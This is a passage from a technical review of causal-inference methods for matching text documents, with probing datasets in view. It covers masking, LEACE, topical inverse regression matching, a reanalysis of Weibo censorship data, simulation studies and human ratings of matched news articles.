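Deleting the listed words would break the sentences that a neural embedding model relies on, so *replacement masking* puts a neutral placeholder where each word stood. "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" then become the same sentence. But the placeholders can still reveal the label. If negative reviews contain more sentiment words than positive ones, the number of placeholders helps predict the label, and if only one class contains listed words, a single placeholder identifies it. Neubrander and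 colleagues therefore fine-tune a language model on masked text and then apply it to the original text. They prove that overlap then worsens gradually as more information leaks. Nobody can estimate how much leaks, so they check what share of the estimated propensities lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

Their fine-tuning also trains the model to predict an outcome, which a probing dataset doesn't have. Someone building one would more likely use a ready-made embedding model, which already distinguishes "loved" from "hated". The researcher would therefore have to embed the masked text and accept the visible placeholders. Also matching on the number of placeholders would balance at least that cue.

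Neubrander and colleagues compared deletion masking with LEACE, a method that projects a representation so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept from it. They tested both on 1,000 simulated document collections modeled on Associated Press articles, with a true effect of 0.5. Of the 20 topics in each collection, one occurred only in treated documents, another only in controls, and the other 18 could act as confounders.

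| Adjustment variables | Documents with propensity outside 0.1–0.9 | Bias with regression | Bias with propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| All 20 topics | 99.98% | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| 18 topics, after deletion masking | 1.7% | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| All 20 topics, after LEACE | 0.02% | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Without masking, almost no documents overlapped. Regression still came fairly close to the truth because its equation had the correct form and could extrapolate from one class to the other. Weighting, which can't extrapolate, did little better than no adjustment. The simulation didn't include matching, but matching can't extrapolate either, so it would probably have performed much like weighting.

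The label-defining words in the simulation occurred in no other topic, which favored masking. Real words often indicate both the label and the topic. "Delicious" expresses praise and shows that the product is food, so deleting it removes some of the information needed to match on product type. Neubrander and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

### Why erasing the label also erases confounders

LEACE restored overlap almost completely, but its estimates were as biased as the unadjusted difference between the groups. Confounders help predict the treatment, so removing everything that predicts it also removes the differences the researcher wanted to adjust for. After LEACE, every coordinate has the same mean in both groups, so a linear regression makes no adjustment and a logistic regression gives every document the same propensity score.

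Suppose that 70% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones are about books, and the rest are about films. If the representation contained only product type, LEACE would give every review the same value, and the researcher would pair reviews at random, regardless of product type. A large embedding would keep much of the information about product type, because LEACE removes only one direction when the label has two classes. But that direction contains the average difference between the classes, including the part due to product type. A balance table computed on the erased coordinates would therefore show equal means even before matching, although books would still be more common among the positive reviews. Anyone who uses LEACE before matching has to check balance on separately measured attributes.

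Feldman and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They predicted each coordinate of an embedding from the treatment, subtracted the prediction and adjusted for the remainder. This produced substantially less bias than adjusting for the original embeddings. Their design explains much of the difference. Both groups were responses to the same original texts, weighted to correct for unequal numbers, so the subtraction had less information about confounders to destroy. They also simulated the outcomes from the remainders, so nothing they had removed could affect the outcome. Their results show that erasure is useful when the groups are already comparable in other respects, which is rarely true of a dataset that needs matching.

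### Keeping only what predicts the outcome

Gui and Veitch (2022) argue in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* that the overlap violation is only apparent, because a researcher doesn't need to adjust for the whole text. In their model, one part of a text depends only on the treatment, another only on the confounders, and a third on both. The researcher can leave the first part out of the adjustment, and overlap holds if the other two don't determine the treatment.

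Nobody has to find these parts explicitly. Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict the outcome Y from the text W, separately for each treatment, and adjust only for the two predictions:

Q₀(W) = E[ Y | T = 0, W ]  and  Q₁(W) = E[ Y | T = 1, W ]

If the model of the text is right, these two numbers contain all the confounding information. The method estimates the direct effect of the treatment while holding fixed the parts of the text that also depend on the confounders.

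The test of the new method used 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products, with five stars as the treatment and one or two stars as the control. The confounder was whether the product was a CD, and the outcomes were simulated. With strong confounding, little noise and a true effect of 1, a baseline that used only the outcome model was off by 0.376 and the new method by 0.059. The new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, depending on the setting, which is too low, but the baseline's intervals almost never contained it.

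Later tests of Gui and Veitch's method were less favorable. Neubrander and colleagues used about 13,500 Amazon reviews of health and personal care products and defined the treatment by lists of positive and negative words. With Gui and Veitch's method, only 2% to 6% of documents had an estimated propensity between 0.1 and 0.9, and at least 85% had one of exactly 0 or 1. With replacement masking and a penalty on extreme propensities, 87% to 98% of documents were between 0.1 and 0.9. Masking also had the lowest mean squared error in three of the four settings. However, Neubrander and colleagues extracted the confounders from the masked text, so masking could not hide any of them.

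Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, used political arguments written by survey participants, some humble and some not. They created confounding by selecting texts based on how respectful readers found them, while preserving overlap. Even so, Gui and Veitch's method gave at least one text a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1 in every simulated dataset. After Tierney and colleagues limited the scores to between 0.1 and 0.9, the estimates resembled the unadjusted difference. Weighting based on simple word counts recovered the true effect.

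Lost overlap is probably only part of the explanation. In the run reported in detail, 67% to 85% of the language model's scores lay between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on the outcome, compared with 83% for word counts. The model may also have failed to capture respectfulness, as Tierney and colleagues suggest. Both groups of critics changed parts of the original procedure, including how it estimates propensities, so their results are stronger evidence against the method in practice than against its theory.

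The theory behind the method is a problem for probing datasets, because the method keeps only the information in the text representation that predicts the outcome. In probing, the outcome is the hidden state, and almost everything in the text affects it. The method would therefore discard almost nothing, and the label would stay in the representation.

### What to match on in a probing dataset

One option is to match on named nuisance variables that the researcher measures separately from the label. In the invented dataset of 1,000 reviews, propensities based on negation and length ranged from 0.38 to 0.84, so every review was in the comparable range. The Bayes error was 0.31, compared with 0.02 for an embedding that reveals sentiment. However, this approach balances only the variables the researcher names.

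The other option is to match on a representation built without the cues that reveal the label. The researcher masks the sentiment words, embeds the masked reviews and looks for close pairs with different labels. The researcher then trains the probe on hidden states from the original, unmasked reviews.

In both cases, the researcher can train a classifier to predict the label from the matching variables before matching. An error rate near zero means that few documents will have comparable documents with a different label. A moderate error rate is harder to interpret. Suppose a classifier can still label 80% of masked reviews correctly, largely because "refund" is more common in negative ones. If "refund" expresses a negative opinion, it should be masked too. If it indicates a topic, such as problems with an order, it should stay unmasked so that matching can balance it. This choice depends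 on how the researcher defines the target concept, so it can't be made from the error rate alone.

### Concepts without a fixed vocabulary

Masking works best for concepts that a word list can capture. Neubrander and colleagues argue that it also applies to other concepts if the researcher can identify and remove the cues that define them. Truth is hard to mask. "The capital of Peru is Quito" is false, but no word in it marks it as false, and replacing "Peru" with "Ecuador" makes it true.

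For simple statements such as "The capital of Peru is Lima," the researcher can mask the last word, whatever it is, instead of masking a list of chosen words. The true version and a false version ending in "Quito" then both read "The capital of Peru is," so they match exactly. But "Lima" probably appears near "Peru" more often than "Quito" does, and a probe could learn this association instead of truth. Matching on the masked sentence doesn't balance the association, so the researcher would have to measure it separately. Because familiar associations are usually true, the true and false statements would overlap on that measure only if the dataset included some surprising truths and some plausible falsehoods.

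Even this kind of masking fails in free-form text. Whether a paragraph about a medicine is true depends on whether its claims match the facts, and deleting those claims would also remove most of the information about the topic.

Unlike sentiment, though, truth may not show in a crude representation of the text. If every city in the dataset appears equally often in true and false statements, counts of individual words can't predict the label, and overlap holds without masking. But as Feldman and colleagues note, a weaker representation may also miss nuisances. Word counts succeeded in the experiment on political arguments, which suggests that they can miss little when the nuisance shows in the choice of words, as respectfulness often does. They would be less useful for a nuisance like plausibility, which depends on how words combine.

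When there is no word list for masking, Neubrander and colleagues suggest using only the penalty on extreme propensities during training. On the Amazon reviews, with the sentiment words left in, this gave 76% to 91% of documents a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. Its mean squared error was higher than full masking's in three of the four settings and lower in the fourth. They haven't tested it on a concept that lacks a vocabulary, and like their masking method, it requires an outcome. The penalty also can't distinguish the label's cues from confounders. With strong confounding and a continuous outcome, raising a fixed penalty weight from 100 to 1,000 brought every propensity into that range but more than doubled the mean squared error.

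For concepts like truth, writing a counterpart may be easier than finding one. Tierney and colleagues did this for humility by having some participants write arguments and others edit them to change only how humble the arguments were. A reader can compare each original with its edited version and judge whether anything else changed.

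## Simulations and reanalyses of matching on topics

Roberts and colleagues designed topical inverse regression matching (TIRM) for studies like the one on censorship, in which the treatment happens outside the text. TIRM matches documents on their topics and on a score for how closely their wording resembles that of treated documents.

### The four steps of TIRM

The method starts from a structural topic model, which is a statistical model of how documents get their words. Each document has its own mix of topics, for example 70% protest and 30% local politics. For each word, the model draws a topic from this mix and then draws a word from the topic's vocabulary. Unlike simpler topic models, it allows treated and control documents to use different words for the same topic. The probability of word v in topic k, for a document with treatment status t, is proportional to

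exp( m_v + a_{k,v} + b_{t,v} + d_{t,k,v} )

Here m_v reflects how common the word is overall, a adjusts for the topic, b adjusts for the treatment, and d adjusts for the treatment within that topic. Most of the adjustments are close to zero.

1. Fit the model to all documents, with treatment as the variable that shifts word choice (the *content covariate*).
2. Take each document's topic proportions from the model, re-estimating those of the controls as though they were treated.
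3. Score how treatment-like each document's wording is.
4. Match on the topic proportions and the score with CEM, adding any confounders from outside the text.

Without the re-estimation in step 2, the same post could get different topic proportions depending on whether censors had deleted it, because the model assumes a different vocabulary for each group. Using the treated group's vocabulary for both groups suits a study of the average effect on the treated.

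Roberts and colleagues call the score in step 3 the *projection*. It averages the treatment adjustments over a document's words:

ρ_t = (1/L) Σ_l [ b_{t,w_l} + Σ_k P(z_l = k) d_{t,k,w_l} ]

L is the number of words, w_l is the word in position l, and P(z_l = k) is the estimated probability that this word came from topic k. Suppose, with invented weights, that two ten-word posts are both about a public march. One contains "protest", which has a weight of 0.8 in censored posts generally and an additional 0.4 within this topic. The other contains "parade", which has a weight of −0.3. If every other word has a weight of zero, the first post scores 0.12 and the second scores −0.03, although they have the same topic.

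Inverse regression is so named because it predicts words from treatment, whereas an ordinary propensity model predicts treatment from words. Roberts and colleagues took the idea from work by Taddy. It is more precise because the variance of the score shrinks with the number of words, not just the number of documents. If the model is correct and the researcher knows which topic each word came from, the score contains all the information in the words about treatment. In practice the researcher has to estimate the topics, so Roberts and colleagues treat this result as an intuition, not a guarantee.

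For the CEM step, they usually cut each topic proportion at 0.1, which roughly separates documents that discuss the topic from those that don't, and divide the score into five or more bins. With 15 topics and eight bins for the score, there are 262,144 possible cells, so the matching is stricter than these coarse cuts suggest. It ignores document length unless the researcher adds it, so a long article can match a short one. An R package by Nielsen, Roberts and Stewart implements the re-estimation, the projection and the matching.

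### Why TIRM uses both topics and wording

Matching on topics alone would treat the protest post and the parade post as interchangeable. A single word can also matter regardless of topic. If censors search for "protest", they may delete posts that only mention it in passing.

Matching on the projection alone has the weakness that King and Nielsen describe for propensity scores in general. It can pair a post about protests with one about pornography because censors are equally likely to delete either. Such pairs are acceptable in theory, but a reader can't tell whether they are a normal result of matching on a probability or a sign that the summary of the text is poor. Roberts and colleagues want matches that people can check, so they also require similar topics.

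The projection is a problem in a probing dataset, where the class label takes the place of the treatment. Words such as "hated" would get the largest weights, so matching on the score would require positive reviews that sound negative, which is the overlap problem again. A researcher could mask the sentiment words before fitting the model, or match on topics without the projection.

### A simulation with a hidden confounder

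Roberts and colleagues tested TIRM against a known answer, using the full text of 3,201 articles on international relations. They kept the real texts and simulated only the treatment and the outcome, because generating artificial documents from their own topic model would have assumed that the model was right.

The confounder X was whether research assistants had coded an article as using quantitative methodology. Quantitative articles had a 10% chance of treatment and the others a 25% chance. The outcome followed

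Y ~ Normal( 0.5X − 0.2T, 0.09 )

The true effect is therefore −0.2, and the second number is the variance. TIRM had access to the text but not to X. Roberts and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times with 15 topics.

The last column of the table below shows the remaining difference between the groups in their share of quantitative articles. It is the bias divided by 0.5, because being quantitative adds 0.5 to the outcome. Before matching, about 19% of treated articles and 42% of controls were quantitative.

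| Method | Bias | 95% intervals containing the true effect | Articles kept | Remaining gap in quantitative articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the true confounder | 0.000 | 95.5% | 3,201 | – |
| TIRM | −0.022 | 82.6% | 1,447 | 4.4 points |
| Topics only | −0.034 | 54.7% | 2,143 | 6.8 points |
| Projection only | −0.032 | 45.6% | 2,693 | 6.4 points |
| No adjustment | −0.113 | 0% | 3,201 | 22.6 points |

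TIRM removed about 80% of the bias without access to the confounder, and either part alone removed about 70%. The projection alone also had three times TIRM's mean squared error, which implies that its estimates varied about twice as much from run to run. TIRM's intervals were still too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the topic model, and they center on a slightly biased estimate.

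The last column matters most for a probing dataset. If the classes were the same size, a rule that guesses the class from whether an article is quantitative would be right 61% of the time before matching and 52% after TIRM. TIRM discarded more than half of the articles, including 227 of about 620 treated ones.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easy in some ways. The treatment effect was the same for every article, so discarding treated articles could not bias the estimate. The test had only one confounder, with two values. They also could not study how the method behaves as the sample grows, because they had a fixed set of real articles.

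The choice of confounder probably helped too. Quantitative articles have a distinctive vocabulary. When Roberts and colleagues fitted 15 topics to the same collection for another analysis, one topic had "variable", "model" and "data" among its top words. A nuisance like negation or sarcasm is less likely to have its own topic.

### Gender and citations

That other analysis tested whether articles by women receive fewer citations because of the authors' perceived gender. Maliniak, Powers and Walter had studied this in 2013 using variables that research assistants spent more than a year coding by hand. Of the 3,201 articles, 333 had only female authors. Roberts and colleagues used TIRM to match these to other articles, and also matched on article age, whether an author had tenure, and whether the article appeared in one of three leading journals.

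Roberts and colleagues checked balance in several ways, including whether the words that best predicted the authors' gender before matching still differed by gender afterward. TIRM balanced these words better than either topic matching or exact matching on the hand-coded variables. But it made balance substantially worse on words that had predicted gender poorly. Roberts and colleagues expect little bias from those words because they were close to balanced before matching.

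Roberts and colleagues used the hand-coded categories to check balance, which most studies can't do. TIRM and topic matching both reduced the largest differences, such as those in quantitative and qualitative methods, but made balance worse for descriptive methods. Matching on the projection alone increased the imbalance in quantitative and formal methods, and in many of the estimated topics. Roberts and colleagues also compared the texts' sequences of characters, which preserve the word order that a topic model ignores. By this measure, texts matched by TIRM were about as similar to each other as texts matched on the hand coding.

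Maliniak and colleagues had estimated a gap of 4.7 citations, and the comparable model after TIRM gave 6.5. Roberts and colleagues conclude that text matching can substitute for hand coding, but the model that gave 6.5 still controlled for the hand-coded variables. Without those controls, the model's coefficients imply that articles by women without tenure received about 60% fewer citations than similar articles by men, compared with 45% fewer with them. This suggests that matching had not fully replaced the hand coding, though the estimates are imprecise because the regression included only 181 articles.

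### Censorship on Weibo

For the censorship study, Roberts and colleagues started with 4,685 users of the Chinese platform Weibo who had at least one post censored in the first half of 2012, and looked at their posts from the second half of the year. They kept posts of more than 15 characters, and used as controls only uncensored posts that were from the same day as a censored post and shared much of its vocabulary. This left 21,503 censored and 54,138 uncensored posts. They fitted 100 topics and matched on the topics, the projection, the date, and the user's earlier rates of posting and censorship.

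The matched data contained 574 uncensored posts and 305 censored posts, about 1.4% of all the censored posts. The two groups of users had almost identical histories, with a previous censorship rate of 0.3% in both. TIRM reduced the differences in topics more than matching on topics alone did, and matching on the projection alone did poorly.

Over the next four weeks, censors removed 0.9% of the censored users' posts and 0.4% of the other users' posts. Another 25% of the censored users' posts and 20% of the others' went missing, either through censorship or because users deleted them. The censored users wrote 600 posts on average and the others 588, an insignificant difference. Roberts and colleagues conclude that censorship leads to more censorship but doesn't discourage people from posting. They describe the results as somewhat sensitive, because an unmeasured confounder that raised the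 odds of censorship by a factor of about 1.6 could explain away the effects on later censorship.

Increasing the number of bins per topic from two to fifteen shrank the sample from 8,283 posts to 50, but the conclusions about later censorship and posting stayed roughly the same.

Roberts and colleagues also print three matched pairs. In one, the uncensored post repeats the censored one and adds a short comment. In another, both posts concern protests in the city of Shifang but differ in tone and point of view. The censored post approvingly describes restaurants refusing to serve the police, while its match explains in official language why the government had stopped an industrial project. A probe trained to detect some other property could use such differences, and checking the balance of topic proportions would not reveal them.

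### A reanalysis with language-model representations

*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) reanalyzed the Weibo data without discarding most of it. Imai and Nakamura instructed two open language models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion, to repeat each post word for word. They recorded each model's hidden state at the last token, a vector of 4,096 numbers for Llama and 1,152 for Gemma.

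The argument for this representation is that a model must have all of a text's information in its internal states to reproduce the text exactly. The guarantee is weaker in practice because Imai and Nakamura use only the last token's hidden state, which they say captures most of the information.

They use a neural network to compress this vector rather than matching on it. The network produces a shorter summary that predicts the outcome, using the same summary for censored and uncensored posts. They do this to drop information that predicts only the treatment, which would otherwise destroy overlap. They then estimate a propensity score from the summary and combine it with the outcome predictions. They applied the method to 75,324 posts and to the 879 matched posts. The table shows the estimated effects of censorship, with standard errors in parentheses.

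| Outcome over four weeks | TIRM, 879 posts | Llama representation, 879 posts | Llama representation, 75,324 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 11.5 (41.2) | −14.7 (21.9) | −16.2 (2.6) |
| Share censored | 0.004 (0.001) | 0.018 (0.002) | 0.012 (under 0.001) |
| Share missing | 0.050 (0.016) | 0.100 (0.022) | 0.065 (0.003) |

Using all the posts, Imai and Nakamura estimate that censorship reduces later posting by about 16 posts, which they interpret as self-censorship. The original study found no such effect, but its 95% interval runs from about −69 to 92 posts, which includes a decline of 16. The new method can't detect a decline in the 879 matched posts either, so discarding almost 99% of the data is enough to explain why the original study found no self-censorship.

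Results from other representations support this reading. Imai and Nakamura also tried Gemma, two ready-made embedding models and a fine-tuned BERT, an older language model. On the full sample, every version showed a significant decline, of between 14 and 24 posts. On the matched sample, the estimates ranged from −15 to 9 posts, and none was distinguishable from zero. All these versions rely on the same users and background variables, so their agreement doesn't rule out a confounder missing from the data.

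The new method's estimate of the effect on later censorship, however, is more than four times TIRM's. Both estimates use the same 879 posts, so sample size can't explain the difference. Imai and Nakamura caution that TIRM's small standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because they are computed with the estimated topics held fixed.

To test which method had adjusted better for the text, Imai and Nakamura added another control, the proportion of 60 keywords associated with censorship or self-censorship. If a method has already captured the relevant content, adding the keywords should barely change its estimate. They measured the change relative to the original estimate:

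R = | τ_with keywords − τ_without | / | τ_without |

| Outcome | TIRM, 879 posts | Llama representation, 879 posts | Llama representation, 75,324 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 5.35 (33.79) | 0.24 (0.68) | 0.08 (0.07) |
| Share censored | 0.20 (0.28) | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.01 (0.003) |
| Share missing | 0.63 (3.42) | 0.28 (0.35) | 0.04 (0.05) |

The new method looks far more stable on the full sample, but this comparison again changes both the method and the amount of data. On the matched posts, the two methods are equally sensitive for the share censored, and for the other two outcomes the standard errors are larger than the estimates. TIRM's 5.35 is a change of about 60 posts in an estimate that was close to zero. Imai and Nakamura had to estimate TIRM's standard errors by resampling, which they note may not be valid for matching. The table is therefore weak evidence that TIRM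 had missed something in the text.

#### Ready-made embeddings

The newer of the two embedding models, Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters), gave results close to Llama's, with a decline of 16 posts and a rise of 0.010 in the share censored. Sentence-BERT, an older and smaller type of model, gave a fall of 0.049 in the share censored. Imai and Nakamura conclude that the quality of the representation matters.

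The Sentence-BERT result is hard to believe, since censors removed less than 1% of later posts in either group of the original matched sample. It is also not quite significant, with a standard error of 0.027. When Imai and Nakamura used the same embeddings in a network that also predicted the treatment, the estimate became a rise of 0.008, so the estimation may be partly at fault, not only the embeddings. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* gives a reason to be cautious about any ready-made embedding, because the embedding's ability to keep different topic mixes apart is assumed rather than proven.

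In Imai and Nakamura's own simulation, the size of the network greatly affected the results. They generated 200 datasets of 5,000 observations with very strong confounding and a true effect of 1. With a network of suitable size, the estimate was off by 1.7 on average, and 96.5% of the 95% intervals contained the true effect. With an unnecessarily large network, the average error rose to 3.3, and coverage fell to 76%.

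The method as a whole doesn't suit a probing dataset, because it needs an outcome and produces no matched texts, but its representations are more useful. The Qwen3 results suggest that a good embedding model can describe posts about as well as a language model's hidden states, with less computation. Matching on the hidden states that the probe takes as input would be self-defeating, since two texts with the same hidden state get the same probe score.

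### Tests in which topics did worse

Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, tested text matching on entirely artificial documents. Their motivating example is that a doctor's notes may reflect a patient's social status even if no other record mentions it. In each dataset, a hidden yes-or-no attribute affected the treatment, the outcome and the text. The true effect was 0.1, but an analysis that ignored the hidden attribute gave −0.1.

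Wood-Doughty and colleagues used three text generators, in increasing order of realism: random draws from a vocabulary of 16 words, a topic model, and a small version of the language model GPT-2. The hidden attribute changed which words the generator favored and, if the generator had them, the topics or opening phrases. They varied the strength of these changes. Each dataset had 10,000 documents. They fitted their model of the text on one half and matched the documents in the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the two estimates. One method matched on topic proportions and another on a propensity score from a classifier that used word counts. The table gives the smallest and largest average errors across the settings.

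| Text generator | Matching on topics | Matching on propensity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-word vocabulary | 0.01–0.19 | 0.05–0.17 |
| Topic model | 0.12–0.20 | 0.07–0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.10–0.17 |

Both methods worked on the simplest texts when the hidden attribute had a strong influence. On the GPT-2 texts, neither removed more than half of the error, and topic matching removed at most a fifth.

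In the most favorable setting with the topic model, topic matching still left an error of 0.12, even though a simple classifier trained on labeled examples could identify the hidden attribute from the text 99% of the time. A lack of information in the text therefore doesn't explain the error. Topics summarize the main variation in a collection, and an attribute can be easy to detect without being part of that variation. Matching a probing dataset on topics would not prevent a probe from detecting a nuisance attribute of this kind.

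The most successful method in these tests used labels for the hidden attribute. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the attribute, estimated how often the classifier was wrong, and used that error rate to correct the effect estimate. When the attribute strongly influenced the GPT-2 texts, the estimate's error fell to 0.01. This supports measuring a nuisance directly when someone can label it, instead of relying on a general summary of the text to capture it. A more accurate propensity classifier did not necessarily improve the estimate, and on the GPT-2 texts, higher accuracy went with slightly larger errors after propensity matching.

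These tests were harder for topic matching than the one with quantitative methodology, because the hidden attribute made randomly chosen words more likely, and those words may not have formed a recognizable theme. Wood-Doughty and colleagues also used simple models of the text, and they don't conclude that text matching can't work.

Weld, West and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, found a similar weakness with more natural text. They took the posting histories of Reddit and Twitter users and inserted posts about events such as a serious illness into half of them. The users with inserted posts were more likely to receive a simulated treatment. The methods had to detect these posts, often just one per user, in histories that averaged 41 posts on Reddit.

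Weld and colleagues tested propensity scores based on topic proportions, but not TIRM. These scores performed worst in nearly all tasks, and in one they did no better than making no adjustment. They suggest that a topic model can overlook a signal that makes up only a small part of a user's history. A single "not" in a long review is a similarly small signal. In another task, eight of the nine methods produced a significant estimate even though the true effect was zero.

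### From known effects to probing datasets

Simulations with a known effect can show that a method fails to balance an attribute even when the text reveals it, and researchers can use them to compare methods on equal terms. But the researchers who design a simulation choose the attribute, and Weld and colleagues warn that simulated datasets often favor their creators' own method. TIRM's success with quantitative methodology is therefore evidence about attributes with a similarly distinctive vocabulary. Wood-Doughty and colleagues' results show that this success shouldn't be generalized to every attribute that a classifier can detect.

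The simulated treatment in the test of TIRM also differs from a class label because it depended partly on chance, not only on the text. The simulation by Neubrander and colleagues models a probing dataset more closely because certain words defined the treatment. In that simulation, the full set of topic proportions left almost no overlap. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) also simulates treatments directly from clinical notes and measures both overlap and bias.

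A small bias in an average effect does not guarantee that the groups are balanced enough for a probing dataset. TIRM left a gap of 4.4 percentage points in one attribute, which hardly matters by itself. But if 100 independent attributes each had a gap of that size, a probe that combined them could identify the class about 67% of the time.

Researchers building a probing dataset can run a more direct test than these simulations, because they don't need an outcome. They label a nuisance, withhold the labels from the matching procedure, match on the text alone, and then count how often the nuisance occurs in each class. If the rates still differ widely, the text summary misses this nuisance. A small difference is encouraging mainly for nuisances that appear in the text in a similar way.

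Testing the probe itself requires a trustworthy comparison. *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* (2023) obtains one for a causal study by selecting a confounded subset of a randomized trial with about 70,000 observations that include text. The full trial gives the true effect, so there is no need to simulate outcomes. To adapt this idea to probes, a researcher could start with texts in which label and nuisance are already independent, select a subset in which they are correlated, and apply matching to that subset. The researcher could then compare the resulting probe with one trained on an equally large random sample of the original texts.

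## Human ratings of matched documents

Researchers can also check matches by having people read them, which requires neither a known effect nor a label for every nuisance. Mozer and colleagues did this on a large scale. They defined each matching method by how it represents texts as numbers and how it measures the distance between them, then collected ratings of the pairs that different combinations produced.

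### The experiment with news articles

The experiment used 3,361 articles that Fox News and CNN published online between January 2014 and May 2015. The 1,796 Fox articles were the treated group and the 1,565 CNN articles were the controls. A good match was a pair of articles about the same story.

Mozer and colleagues built 26 representations. Nine were word counts with different vocabularies and weights, twelve came from topic models with 10, 30, 50 or 100 topics, and five averaged the embeddings of an article's words. The researchers combined each representation with five distances: Euclidean, Mahalanobis, cosine, the difference in propensity scores, and CEM, which sets the distance to zero if two articles share a cell and to infinity otherwise. For every distance except CEM, they chose a caliper based on the distances between all 2.8 million possible pairs.

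Of the 130 combinations, 13 found no matches. The others found between 41 and 1,605 pairs each, and 30,647 different pairs in total. More than three-quarters of these pairs were each found by only one combination, so the choice of method largely determines which matches a researcher gets.

Rating every pair would have cost too much, so Mozer and colleagues drew a sample of 505 pairs, including 50 that no method had selected. Paid workers and volunteers rated the pairs online from 0 to 10. The instructions defined 0 as unrelated events, 3 as different but somewhat related events, 5 as similar kinds of events, 7 as the same event with possibly different details, and 10 as nearly identical in event and details. The raters first practiced on three pairs and learned the expected scores. One of these, with an expected score of 0, paired a macaroni and cheese recall with a murder case.

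Between six and eleven people rated each pair. Mozer and colleagues excluded 52 of the 505 participants for failing an attention check. In earlier pilot surveys, average ratings from two different groups of participants correlated at 0.85 or higher, so people seem to agree fairly well on whether two articles cover the same story.

### Many poor matches or a few good ones

Three of the methods show the trade-off between the number of matches and their quality.

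| Representation | Distance | Pairs found | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 topics and wording score | CEM, two bins | 1,605 | 1.4 |
| 30 topics and wording score | CEM, three bins | 50 | 5.7 |
| Weighted word counts | Cosine | 582 | 7.1 |

Both CEM methods are versions of TIRM, which matches documents on their topics and on how treatment-like their wording is. The first found more pairs than any other method, but their average rating of 1.4 is below the score for "somewhat related" events. The second found much better matches, with an average rating of 5.7, but very few of them. Cosine distance on word counts found over ten times as many pairs as the second method, with a higher average rating of 7.1. The standard errors of these averages range from about 0.4 to 1.4 across methods, so the gap between 5.7 and 7.1 could be due to chance, but the gap between 1.4 and 7.1 is too large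 for that.

The first method has 11 variables with two bins each, which makes 2,048 cells. Ten topics cover 16 months of news, so each topic includes many stories, and two articles can share a cell because both are about plane crashes or both are about Congress. A method that matches most of the articles must also match some articles about stories that the other outlet never covered.

The second method has 31 variables with three bins each, or about 618 trillion cells, although many are impossible because topic proportions add up to 1. To be matched, two articles about the same story must fall into the same bin on all 31 variables. Suppose they have a 95% chance of doing so on each variable, independently. They would then share a cell 57% of the time with 11 variables but only 20% of the time with 31. An extra cut makes agreement on each variable less likely, and at 90% per variable they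 would share a cell only 4% of the time with 31 variables. CEM rejects a pair that falls just on either side of a cut on one variable, however similar the articles are otherwise.

Mozer and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of bins, but the two methods also differ in the number of topics. More topics generally improved the ratings, so the number of bins probably doesn't explain the whole contrast.

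Cosine distance avoids the problem by adding up similarities over all words. For two articles with word weights x and y, it is

D = 1 − Σ xₖyₖ / ( √Σ xₖ² · √Σ yₖ² )

TF-IDF, a common weighting scheme, multiplies a word's count by a number that is larger for rarer words. Suppose, with invented weights, that one article has 10 for "AirAsia", 4 for "plane" and 3 for "search". A second article that has "storm" instead of "search", with the same weight, is at a cosine distance of 0.07 from the first. A third that has "Germanwings" instead of "AirAsia" is at a distance of 0.80 from the first. A topic model might give all three nearly the same topic proportions, because they are all about plane crashes. The researcher can also adjust the caliper gradually, whereas going from two bins to three changes the cells abruptly.

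Matches based on word counts received average ratings from 0.4 to 7.2, depending on the distance measure and the settings. The best topic model and the best averaged embeddings both reached 6.4.

The features that help this method find articles about the same story make it worse at balancing some nuisance variables. Doubling every word count in an article leaves its cosine distances unchanged, so a long text can match a short one. TF-IDF also gives little weight to common words, and many of the versions Mozer and colleagues tested dropped the most common ones, so a word like "not" would have little or no effect on the match. Someone who wanted to balance length or negation would have to add them as separate variables.

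### Predicting the ratings from distances

Mozer and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings, so that researchers could assess new methods without recruiting new raters. Its inputs for each pair of documents were 104 distances, one for each combination of the 26 representations and the four distance metrics other than CEM, and the squares of those distances. They used the lasso, a form of regression that drops inputs of little use, and it kept 19 of the 208 inputs. Most of the predictive power came from two of them, the cosine distances on unweighted word counts and on 100 topics.

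On 472 new pairs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average human ratings. This is high, but the pairs ranged from unrelated articles to near copies, which are easy to tell apart. Choosing among pairs found by a single method is harder. For those pairs, the researchers conservatively estimate that the predictions explain about 55% of the variation in ratings, compared with the 89% implied by a correlation of 0.94.

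They also used the model to make the average ratings of the methods more precise, since some methods had only four rated pairs:

estimated quality = average prediction for all pairs + weighted average of (rating − prediction) for the rated pairs

If the model predicts an average rating of 6.8 for a method's pairs, but people rate the sampled pairs an average of 0.3 points higher than predicted, the estimate is 7.1. Adding the 0.3 corrects for the model's errors, so a poor model would make the estimate less precise but would hardly bias it.

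The model learned only from news articles, and Mozer and colleagues warn against applying it to other kinds of documents. The model's predictions also omit anything the raters ignored.

### Matching on embeddings

The embeddings in this experiment were averages of word vectors, which ignore word order. In *Causal Matching with Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Kennard and colleagues (2023) used SPECTER, a language model that produces one embedding from a scientific paper's title and abstract. They studied how hiding authors' names affected review scores at the machine learning conference ICLR, where reviewers could see the names in 2017 but not in 2018. However, the topics of the papers may also have changed between the two years. The conference had 490 submissions in 2017 and 910 in 2018.

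1. Compute an embedding for every paper.
2. Take the smaller group, here the 2017 papers, as the group to match.
3. Cluster very similar papers within this group, using a maximum cosine distance of 0.1.
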